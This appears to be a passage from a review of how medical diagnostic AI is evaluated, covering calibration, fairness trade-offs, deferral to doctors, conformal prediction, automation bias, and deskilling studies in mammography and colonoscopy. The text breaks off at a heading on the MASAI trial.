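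Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, trained simple models on patients from five Asian countries, where between 16% and 61% of the patients had dengue, and tested each model on the other datasets. Correcting for prevalence improved calibration in 20 of 28 pairings. The patients also differed in age, which this correction cannot account for.

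The correction can make a model's probabilities less accurate, as it would have for the coronary model in Innsbruck. Because 44% of patients there had blocked arteries, compared with 31% in the training data, the formula would have raised every probability, even though the model was already overestimating risk.

### Repairing the probabilities

The alternative is to recalibrate on patients from the new setting whose outcomes are known. More flexible recalibration methods need more data.

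| Method | What it changes | Data needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | Multiplies all odds by a fixed number | The old and new prevalence | The disease looks different in the new setting |
| Intercept only | Adds one number to all log odds | Enough local cases to measure the overall rate | The probabilities are too extreme or too timid |
| Logistic (Platt scaling) | Shifts and stretches the log odds | Enough cases to estimate a slope too | The calibration curve bends |
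| Isotonic | Fits any curve that never falls as the score rises | Many cases across the whole range | Small samples, where it follows chance |
| Refitting the model | Relearns the weight of each input | A large local sample | The local sample is small |

Even intercept-only recalibration needs many people when the disease is rare. With 100 local cases, the observed rate is uncertain by about 20% in either direction, and at a prevalence of 0.8% it takes 12,500 people to find 100 cases. The computer scientists Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that isotonic regression matched or beat Platt scaling once there were about 1,000 examples. But 1,000 people screened at that prevalence would include only about eight cases, which is far too few to fit a calibration curve.

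Developers of image software often use temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number. This makes the probabilities less extreme but cannot move them all up or down. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested it on 30 medical image tasks and found that it did not correct for changed prevalence. Also adding a constant to the scores, and weighting the data by the expected prevalence, kept the calibration error close to zero and reduced the penalty for wrong decisions by a quarter on average compared with no recalibration. Of 53 papers using the same image collections, one mentioned recalibration.

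Apart from refitting, these repairs don't make a model better at telling sick people from healthy ones. They don't change how the model ranks patients, except that isotonic regression may give the same probability to patients the model had ranked differently. They also copy any errors in the local diagnoses, and they last only until the patients or the care change again, so hospitals have to monitor calibration in use.

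A well-calibrated model can still harm patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe how this can happen when predictions are self-fulfilling. If a model gives a patient a poor chance of surviving, and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have worked, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct. Recalibrating the model on data from such patients would confirm the error.

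### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 performance measures by two criteria in their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025). A measure should be "proper", meaning that a model which gives the true probabilities gets the best expected score, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the harms of errors correctly. Seventeen measures met both criteria and 14 met one. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV and ignores healthy people correctly cleared, met neither.

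They recommend reporting four things: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the probabilities given to people with and without the disease. They also allow sensitivity, specificity and PPV as extra description.

ADNEX shows why properness matters. Recalibrating it made the probabilities more accurate and raised sensitivity, but plain accuracy and F1 got markedly worse. A team choosing between the two versions by either measure would have kept the one that understated women's risk of cancer. Such a choice is becoming more likely as the F score becomes more common in medical papers. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* counted fewer than 100 medical papers mentioning the F score in 2013 and nearly 3,000 in 2023.

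The main dispute is over AUROC. In a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues call it misleading because it gives weight to thresholds that no clinician would use. They want AUROC or average net benefit calculated only over clinically sensible thresholds, and calibration checked near the decision threshold. Flores and colleagues add that AUROC scores a model as if it had already been perfectly recalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUROC because it mixes ranking with judgements about harm and no longer has a simple meaning.

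Cabitza's group has the stronger argument for software with one fixed threshold, since most of the ROC curve describes settings that the software will never use. But the guidance doesn't rely on AUROC to show usefulness, and net benefit at the chosen threshold already addresses the objection. Checking calibration near the threshold does add something useful. Flores and colleagues show that decisions at a given threshold are right as long as people with a predicted risk above it have a true risk above it, and people with a predicted risk below it have a true risk below it, even if calibration is poor elsewhere.

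Flores and colleagues also object that decision curves don't show which of two models is better when their curves cross, and propose averaging performance over the plausible range of prevalence. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, warn that net benefit at one threshold cannot simply be added to net benefit at another. An average requires someone to decide how much each threshold counts. Millard and colleagues suggest a more modest extension, a second decision curve that shows how much recalibration could increase net benefit.

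### No numerical standard

No regulator or reporting standard appears to set a numerical limit on calibration error. The American, British and WHO targets described earlier cover sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and failed tests. The reporting standard TRIPOD+AI calls for the average error, the slope and a plot, according to *Beyond discrimination*, but sets no pass mark for them. Some clinical guidelines set a pass mark only for how well a model ranks patients. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* requires an AUROC above 0.8 before it rates a prediction model as reliable. For calibration, it requires only that at least one good external study has assessed it.

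One reason may be that many authorised classifiers show the doctor a flag but no probability, so there is nothing to calibrate. Another may be that a classifier could meet a single limit and still be badly wrong about some patients' risk. The screening software that stated twice the true risk for everyone it flagged would pass a limit of 1 percentage point on ECE. A useful requirement would have to specify the range of probabilities around the threshold and the groups of patients for which it must hold.

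### Models that work less well for some patients

Suppose a model gives a 10% risk to each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 150 of the women and 50 of the men turn out to be sick. Overall, 10% of the patients are sick, so the model looks calibrated, but it understates the women's risk, which is 15%, and overstates the men's, which is 5%.

Otabor and colleagues checked, by sex, race and age, how well EchoNext-Mini estimates the probability that a patient has any of the heart conditions. The AUROC ranged only from 0.78 to 0.81 across sexes and races. It fell from 0.77 in patients under 65 to 0.73 in those aged 80 and over. The calibration slope also fell with age, from 0.91 to 0.79, so the probabilities were too extreme for the oldest patients. A single test can't settle whether a model is fair, and they say their checks are not evidence of equitable use.

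Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms*, trained networks on three public collections holding about 700,000 chest X-rays. The networks more often classed a sick patient's X-ray as normal if the patient was female, Black, under 20 or on Medicaid (the US insurance for people with low incomes), where the collections recorded these details. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that errors in the labels and differences in how common disease was in each group could produce similar gaps, even with an unbiased network. This objection is serious because programs had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports.

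Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) avoided the labelling problem in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* by using 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result. One program, DeepDerm, detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Another, ModelDerm, detected 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin. Age can matter as much. Tuttle and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model missed a far larger share of cases among the youngest patients than among the oldest.

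A model can pass a calibration check in every group and still be unfair if it predicts the wrong outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Near the top of the range of scores, they had 26% more chronic conditions. Choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those selected from 18% to 47%.

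### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

When a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect test's share of cases missed, share of flags correct and rate of false alarms cannot all be the same for both groups.

Take a group of n people with prevalence p. The software finds p × (1 − FNR) × n cases, where FNR is the share of cases it misses. If a share PPV of its flags are correct, each case found comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the number of healthy people, (1 − p) × n, gives the false-alarm rate, FPR:

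FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this relation in a 2017 paper about scores that predict reoffending. The screening programme can be split into two groups of 100,000, both with a miss rate of 20% and a PPV of 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Sick people | 800 | 400 |
| Cases found | 640 | 320 |
| False alarms | 1,493 | 747 |
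| Healthy people | 99,200 | 99,600 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 0.75% |

A healthy person in group A is twice as likely as one in group B to be recalled needlessly. If the programme raised B's false-alarm rate to 1.5% and still found 320 cases, only about 18% of the flags in B would be correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for probabilities in 2016. The conflict disappears only if prevalence is equal in both groups or the test makes no errors.

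The result depends on the recorded prevalences being accurate. If doctors have diagnosed the disease less often in group B because its members get fewer tests, the recorded 0.4% is too low. Some of the apparent false alarms in group B are then cases that doctors missed, and a model fitted to those records will also underestimate how common the disease is in group B.

### What to equalise, and whether to use separate thresholds

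In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) propose equalising sensitivity across groups, or both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. They argue that a sick person's chance of being detected should not depend on their group.

Others would require a stated probability to mean the same thing in every group, so that doctors can apply the same threshold rule to every patient. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that forcing error rates to match makes decisions worse, often for the group it was meant to protect. However, in the two groups above, a finding that means a 3% risk in group A means only about 1.5% in group B, because the starting odds are half as high. With a threshold of 2%, the programme would recall a patient in group A but not a patient in group B with an identical scan, and it would find a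 smaller share of the cases in group B.

Separate thresholds can serve either aim. Sometimes the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. If a score of 60 corresponds to a 2% risk in men and 4% in women, a lower cut-off for women can apply the same risk threshold to both sexes. Cardiologists have done something similar with troponin, a protein that a damaged heart releases into the blood. Healthy women have lower levels than healthy men, and one widely used test has a cut-off of 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) found that introducing separate cut-offs in Scotland, together with a more sensitive test, increased the number of women identified with heart damage by 42% and the number of men by 6%. Even after this change, women with heart damage were less than half as likely as men with heart damage to have a procedure to reopen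 their arteries (15% against 34%).

Different thresholds on risk itself are harder to defend. Suppose the software finds 70% of cases in group B, and the programme lowers B's threshold to reach the 80% it achieves in group A. The lower threshold finds 40 more cases, but if specificity in B falls from 99.2% to 96.8%, it also raises about 2,390 more false alarms, or 60 for each extra case. A programme with a 2% threshold accepts at most 49 false alarms per extra case, so by its own standard the change harms group B as a whole. The change is justified if a missed case does more harm in B, for instance because its members return for screening less often and the next chance to find the cancer comes later. In that case the threshold rule itself gives B a lower threshold, and the programme should state the reason.

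Setting thresholds by race is also open to objection because race is a poor proxy for biology and records of it are unreliable. Until 2021, the standard US formula for kidney function raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay referral or placement on the transplant list. An expert task force then recommended a formula without race. Otabor and colleagues had to take race from administrative records, which lacked it for 2,742 patients. Small groups are also a practical obstacle, because setting and testing a threshold for a group requires enough sick people from that group.

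Equal error rates can also come from making the software worse for the patients it served best. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) found that the training methods that equalised error rates did so by lowering performance for every group. Requiring a minimum sensitivity and specificity in each group avoids this, because worsening the results for one group does not help the software reach the minimum in another. If the software falls short in one group, training it on more data from that group can reduce both false negatives and false positives. Daneshjou and colleagues retrained the skin programs on some of their own photographs, which included many of dark skin, and the performance gap between light and dark skin closed.

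## Dividing the work between the software and the doctor

Sensitivity, specificity and calibration describe the software alone. In most clinics a doctor sees its output or reads the cases it leaves, so the diagnosis depends on both. Their joint accuracy can't be worked out from separate figures for each, because it also depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

### How two sets of errors combine

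Suppose the software and a radiologist each miss 20% of the 800 sick people in the screening programme, and the programme recalls anyone either of them flags. It then misses only the people both miss. If their errors are unrelated, that is 20% of 20%, or 4%. But a faint early tumour is hard for both to see. If the software also misses half of the cases the radiologist misses, the programme misses 10%.

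False alarms add up in the same way. The software flags 1.5% of healthy people. If the radiologist flags 3% and the errors are unrelated, the programme recalls about 4.5% of healthy people, or 1,443 more people than the radiologist would have recalled alone. The table shows the benefit of these extra recalls.

| Share of the radiologist's misses that the software also misses | Cases found by either | Extra cases compared with the radiologist alone | Extra false alarms per extra case |
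|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (unrelated errors) | 768 | 128 | 11 |
| 50% | 720 | 80 | 18 |
| 90% | 656 | 16 | 90 |

A programme with a 2% threshold accepts up to 49 false alarms per extra case found, so it should add the software in the first two situations but not in the last, even though the software's own sensitivity is 80% in all three.

The radiologist usually looks at the software's flag and decides whether to dismiss it, so the result also depends on how well doctors judge the software's advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement from five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question the hope that doctors and software will catch each other's errors. Some doctors follow wrong advice, and others reject correct advice.

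### Sorting cases by score

Software can also reduce the number of readings doctors do. Suppose the programme clears the 60,000 people with the lowest scores without a reading, and they include 24 of the 800 cases. If a radiologist would have found half of those 24, the programme avoids 60,000 readings but misses 12 cases that a radiologist would have found. A more cautious approach is to have at least one radiologist read every image. MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, used the score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

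With two cut-offs, the software can decide the cases with the lowest and highest scores and refer the uncertain ones in between to a doctor. Researchers from Vara, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Essen University Hospital tested this "decision-referral" approach on nearly 1.2 million past mammograms from eight German screening sites, as Ridley reports in *Radiologists and AI*. However, the software's score alone does not show where a doctor would do better, because a radiologist may be no more accurate than the software on the uncertain cases.

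### Learning when to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that learns at which classifier scores doctors do better than the classifier. It works with any existing classifier because it needs only the classifier's score. For each patient, it either accepts the classifier's answer or sends the case to doctors, who read it without seeing the software's output.

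To train software that defers some cases to doctors, developers need the software's score, the doctors' opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past patients. From these they estimate how scores are distributed within each of four groups, the sick and healthy patients whom doctors flagged and the sick and healthy patients whom doctors cleared. They can then work out the benefits and harms of deferring at each score. Suppose the software flags 1,000 people with similar scores, of whom 50 are sick. If doctors would correctly clear 800 of the healthy people but miss 10 of the sick, deferring avoids 800 false alarms and adds 10 missed cases. If a missed case is as bad as 49 false alarms, those 10 count as 490 false alarms, so deferring is better. If it is as bad as 99, they count as 990, so the software should decide.

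Few of the past patients were sick, so the estimates are noisy. Dvijotham and colleagues found that many different pairs of cut-offs can fit a small set equally well but perform differently on new patients. CoDoC smooths the four distributions before choosing the cut-offs, which leaves one clear region for deferral.

The developers tested CoDoC on past cases from Britain, the United States and Bangladesh. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, in percent. Where CoDoC has two results, they tuned one for sensitivity and the other for specificity.

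| Test data | Doctors alone | Software alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers and arbitration | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 or 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US mammograms, first dataset, one reader | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 or 50.0 / 91.2 |
| US mammograms, second dataset, one reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis, five products | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.5–92.8 / 62.5–69.1 | 89.2–91.8 / 64.2–71.7 |

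The British sensitivities look low because the study counted every cancer found within 39 months of the mammogram, including some that were probably too small to see at the time. The test set had 25,856 women, 414 of them with cancer. The sensitive setting found about 14 more cancers than two radiologists and raised about 250 more false alarms, or about 18 for each extra cancer. The other setting found at least as many cancers as the two radiologists, with fewer false alarms and 1.4 fewer human readings per woman.

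The second American dataset contained only about 30 cancers in its test half, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means one missed case. For tuberculosis, CoDoC made a statistically significant improvement with three of the five products, reducing false alarms by 5% to 15%. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the score could have produced a significant improvement with the other two. Deferring to doctors helps only if they do better than the software in some identifiable range of scores.

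All these results combine software scores with opinions that doctors had already recorded in ordinary work. A radiologist who received only the deferred cases would see more cancers than usual and would know that the software had not settled them. Either could change how the radiologist reads.

Other researchers have trained the classifier and the deferral rule together. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added an estimate of the model's uncertainty. For detecting fluid around the lungs, this cut the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% at the same F1 score. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that, in staging liver scarring, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring.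 Dividing cases between them cut the number that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a rule for referring uncertain cases that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The software gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. Over many patients, the set includes the true diagnosis at least as often as a rate chosen in advance, such as 95%. The common version works like this:

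1. Take 99 patients with known diagnoses whose data played no part in training the model.
2. Give each patient a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 95th, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Say it is 0.70.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a misfit score of 0.70 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

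The software labels a patient with a 10% probability of cancer "healthy" and one with an 80% probability "cancer". A patient with a 40% probability gets both labels, and the case goes to a doctor.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99. The misfit score of that patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below the 95th score at least 95 times in 100. *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration* (2025) gives the range as 95% to 96% for a sample of this size. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but such a model produces more sets that contain both diagnoses, so more cases go to the doctor.

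The 95% is an average over all the samples of 99 patients that a hospital might have drawn. The true rate for a particular sample typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points and has about a one in 40 chance of being below 90%, according to a formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). With 9,999 patients, the typical difference is about 0.2 points.

A guarantee over all patients can be worthless for the sick ones. In the screening programme, a 95% guarantee allows 5,000 wrong sets per 100,000 people, and only 800 of those people have cancer. The software could therefore leave "cancer" out of the set for all 800 and still meet its guarantee. A sample of 99 people will usually include one sick person or none, so the healthy people determine the 95th score. If the model gives nearly all of them a cancer probability below 5%, that score might be 0.05, and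 the software would list "cancer" only for people with a probability of at least 95%, which few early cancers would reach.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) confirms that the standard method does not generally guarantee the rate within each class. Running the four steps separately on sick and healthy people fixes this. The cut-off for "cancer" then comes from 99 people with cancer, and at least 95% of cancer patients will have "cancer" in their set. At a prevalence of 0.8%, finding 99 people with cancer requires screening about 12,400. With fewer than 19 sick people, the method can't set a 95% cut-off and has to list "cancer" for everyone.

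The same problem affects groups of patients. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that an overall guarantee does not cover subgroups and may fail when the patient population changes.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) advises against using conformal prediction to choose which cases the software may decide alone. If the software lists both possible diagnoses for 60 of 100 patients, those lists can't be wrong, so all five errors that a 95% guarantee allows can fall among the 40 patients given a single diagnosis, which would make one in eight of those diagnoses wrong. A programme meant to clear people automatically should measure the error rate among the people it clears.

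### Early mammography aids

When CoDoC defers a case to the doctor, it never shows the doctor the software's output. Most products do show it, and the longest experience with this comes from American breast screening. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram. By 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, raised its payment for the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in the Medicare population. The cost exceeded $400 million a year.

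The early evidence came largely from laboratories, where researchers measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, from 2003, also measured its effect on radiologists. Nineteen of them read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With the software, the radiologists recalled the woman in 42.1% of cancer readings, up from 32.2%, and in 23.9% of other readings, up from 16.9%. The same changes in the invented screening programme would lead to 79 more cases being found and about 6,900 more false alarms, or 88 for each extra case.

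In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied ordinary practice at 66 American facilities between 2003 and 2009. They compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software to 129,807 read without it.

| | With software | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
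| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The software did not improve accuracy. It increased only the detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early abnormality that contributes heavily to overdiagnosis. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result, so inexperience does not explain it.

Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it covers a subgroup. The study was also observational, so the mammograms read with the software may have differed from the others in ways that the analysis missed. The software could plausibly have lowered sensitivity, though, because in earlier work radiologists were more likely to miss a visible tumour if the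 software had not marked it.

The failure was largely due to false marks. On the most optimistic estimate, for every 1,000 women, the software would reveal one cancer that the radiologist would have missed and put 2,000 to 4,000 marks on harmless tissue, which the radiologist would have to dismiss. In a commentary published with the study, the physician Joshua Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for the software, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

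### What a reader study can show

Makers now usually test doctors and software together in a reader study before any clinical trial. Several doctors read the same set of cases with and without the software, and the researchers compare the results with a reference standard. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, Dang, Chazard and colleagues (2022) had 12 radiologists read 314 mammograms in two sessions four weeks apart, so that they would forget the cases.

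When each doctor reads the same cases with and without the software, differences between doctors and between patients largely cancel out, so a few hundred cases can be enough. But 12 radiologists reading 314 mammograms twice produce more than 7,500 readings from only 12 people. The analysis has to allow for variation among doctors as well as cases, or the confidence interval will be too narrow to apply to other radiologists.

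A reader study measures what doctors can do with the software in a test, which usually contains far more sick patients than a clinic would see, and the readers know it. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the cases will probably look longer and recall more readily than one who expects it in one case out of 125. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to study this effect in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, using a collection in which half the women had cancer, more than 60 times the rate in the invented programme. Their radiologists read everything first without the software and then with it six weeks later, so practice could account for some of any improvement.

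Readers in a test have no patients waiting, no list to finish and no recalls to explain. The test also ends before they can become careless or learn which flags to ignore. The 2003 study of early mammography aids had all these limits.

Not all recent reader studies show a benefit from the software. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of software for three-dimensional mammograms, found that using it did not significantly improve any measure of accuracy for either junior or senior radiologists.

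### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, or to overlook what the software does not flag. The FDA considers it when deciding which software to regulate as a device. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists. They told the radiologists that an AI system would suggest a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

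| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, chose the right category less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The drop can't be assumed to be the same size in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone.

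In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with the software's marks and once without. On scans where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the mark and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so it is uncertain whether very experienced readers are unaffected by wrong marks.

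Automation bias can reduce the benefit of independent errors. The software in the screening programme misses 160 cases, and a radiologist working independently would find 128 of them. If the radiologist were reassured by the missing flags and found only 80, the programme would miss 10% of all cases instead of 4%, even though separate tests of the software and the radiologist would still show unrelated errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible, though untested, that the fluent text of language models worsens the bias.

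### Which doctors benefit

If software helped less accurate radiologists most, hospitals could give it only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested this with 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 findings on chest X-rays. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding, and the researchers measured how far it was from the reference probability on a scale of 0 to 100. Without the software, the average error ranged from about 6 points for the best radiologist to 14 for the worst.

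The software's effect on individual radiologists ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a deterioration of 1.3. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, previous use of AI and skill without the software did not predict who would benefit. Radiologists who were better on their own generally remained better with help. A September 2026 meta-analysis on fractures, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, likewise found that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using it, after allowing for the type of scan.

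Earlier studies may have found larger gains for less skilled radiologists because of a statistical artefact. A radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance will probably do better on them next time, with or without software. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they used the same cases for both, they found a strong link between low skill and large benefit.

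The accuracy of the advice mattered more than which doctor received it. When the software's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points out, their error rose by 16.8 points. Only 371 readings had advice that far off, compared with 176,130 in the accurate group. Experience gave some protection in the mammography and aneurysm experiments but did not predict benefit here, perhaps because those experiments isolated the cases with wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues averaged over advice that was mostly good.

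### Remedies

Explaining the software's reasoning might help doctors reject bad advice. A randomised study tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw only a model's predictions, and others also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For some patients, the researchers used a deliberately biased model.

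| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, even though they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Chance could explain that small gain. The result applies to explanations that highlight areas of an image. A written reason might work better, but might also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

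Training has not solved the problem either. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study were introduced to the software and saw examples of its predictions before they started, but its large errors still misled them. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have reduced the harm. Dratsch suggested teaching users how the system reasons, showing them its confidence and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. His experiment did not test any of these measures.

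Hiding the software's output when its confidence is low, as CoDoC does for the cases it defers, would remove some bad advice but not the worst. In the chest X-ray study, all 371 of the largest errors overstated the probability of disease by more than 80 points, which means the software gave a probability above 80% to a finding whose reference probability was below 20%. A rule that hid only probabilities near 50% would have left all of these errors on the screen. Such a rule works only if the software's confidence is well calibrated on the kinds of case where it fails.

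Asking doctors to record their own reading before they see the output protects against a different error. If the screening programme keeps every recall made at that first reading, a radiologist can't withdraw one because the software didn't flag it. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier trials of mammography aids in which radiologists recorded one reading without the software and another immediately after seeing its marks. This method takes longer because the doctor reads every case in full, and it doesn't stop the doctor from accepting a false flag afterwards. A radiologist who knows that the software will check the image may also read less carefully the first time. None of the experiments on wrong advice described here compared reading first with seeing the output at once, so the case for reading first rests mainly on reasoning.

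### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on software every day may get worse at working without it, and would then be less able to catch its errors. In colonoscopy, software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

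The study did not assign doctors or patients at random to the two periods, and the patients differed somewhat between them. The fall was of similar size after adjusting for age, sex and other factors. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many growths they find. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload could explain the result. The rate of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

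A Norwegian trial from June 2026 followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

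| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After the software was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times the odds at the start (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), after adjustment for differences between the doctors, so the trial showed neither a loss nor a gain in skill. For experienced doctors, the odds after removal were 0.93 times the odds before (0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the uncertainty around the Polish figure extends to 0.89 and the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Unlike these Norwegian figures, the Polish estimate is also adjusted for patients' age and sex.

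The Norwegian trial is the stronger evidence because it measured the same doctors at each stage, but it is not conclusive. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results later for doctors who trained with the software, but it assessed only six.

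Budzyń and colleagues suggest that, if the Polish result is right, trials comparing colonoscopy with and without the software may overstate its benefit when doctors in the comparison group have already used it. Those doctors' unaided performance may have fallen. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking who did the unaided examinations in each trial.

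## What trials in real clinics have shown

Tests on stored images can't show what happens to patients after a doctor acts on the software's advice, so researchers have to use the software in a working clinic, preferably on patients assigned to it at random, and follow them. Breast screening has the best evidence of this kind, because the programmes are large and many of the cancers a screen misses are found before the next screen.

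### The MASAI trial

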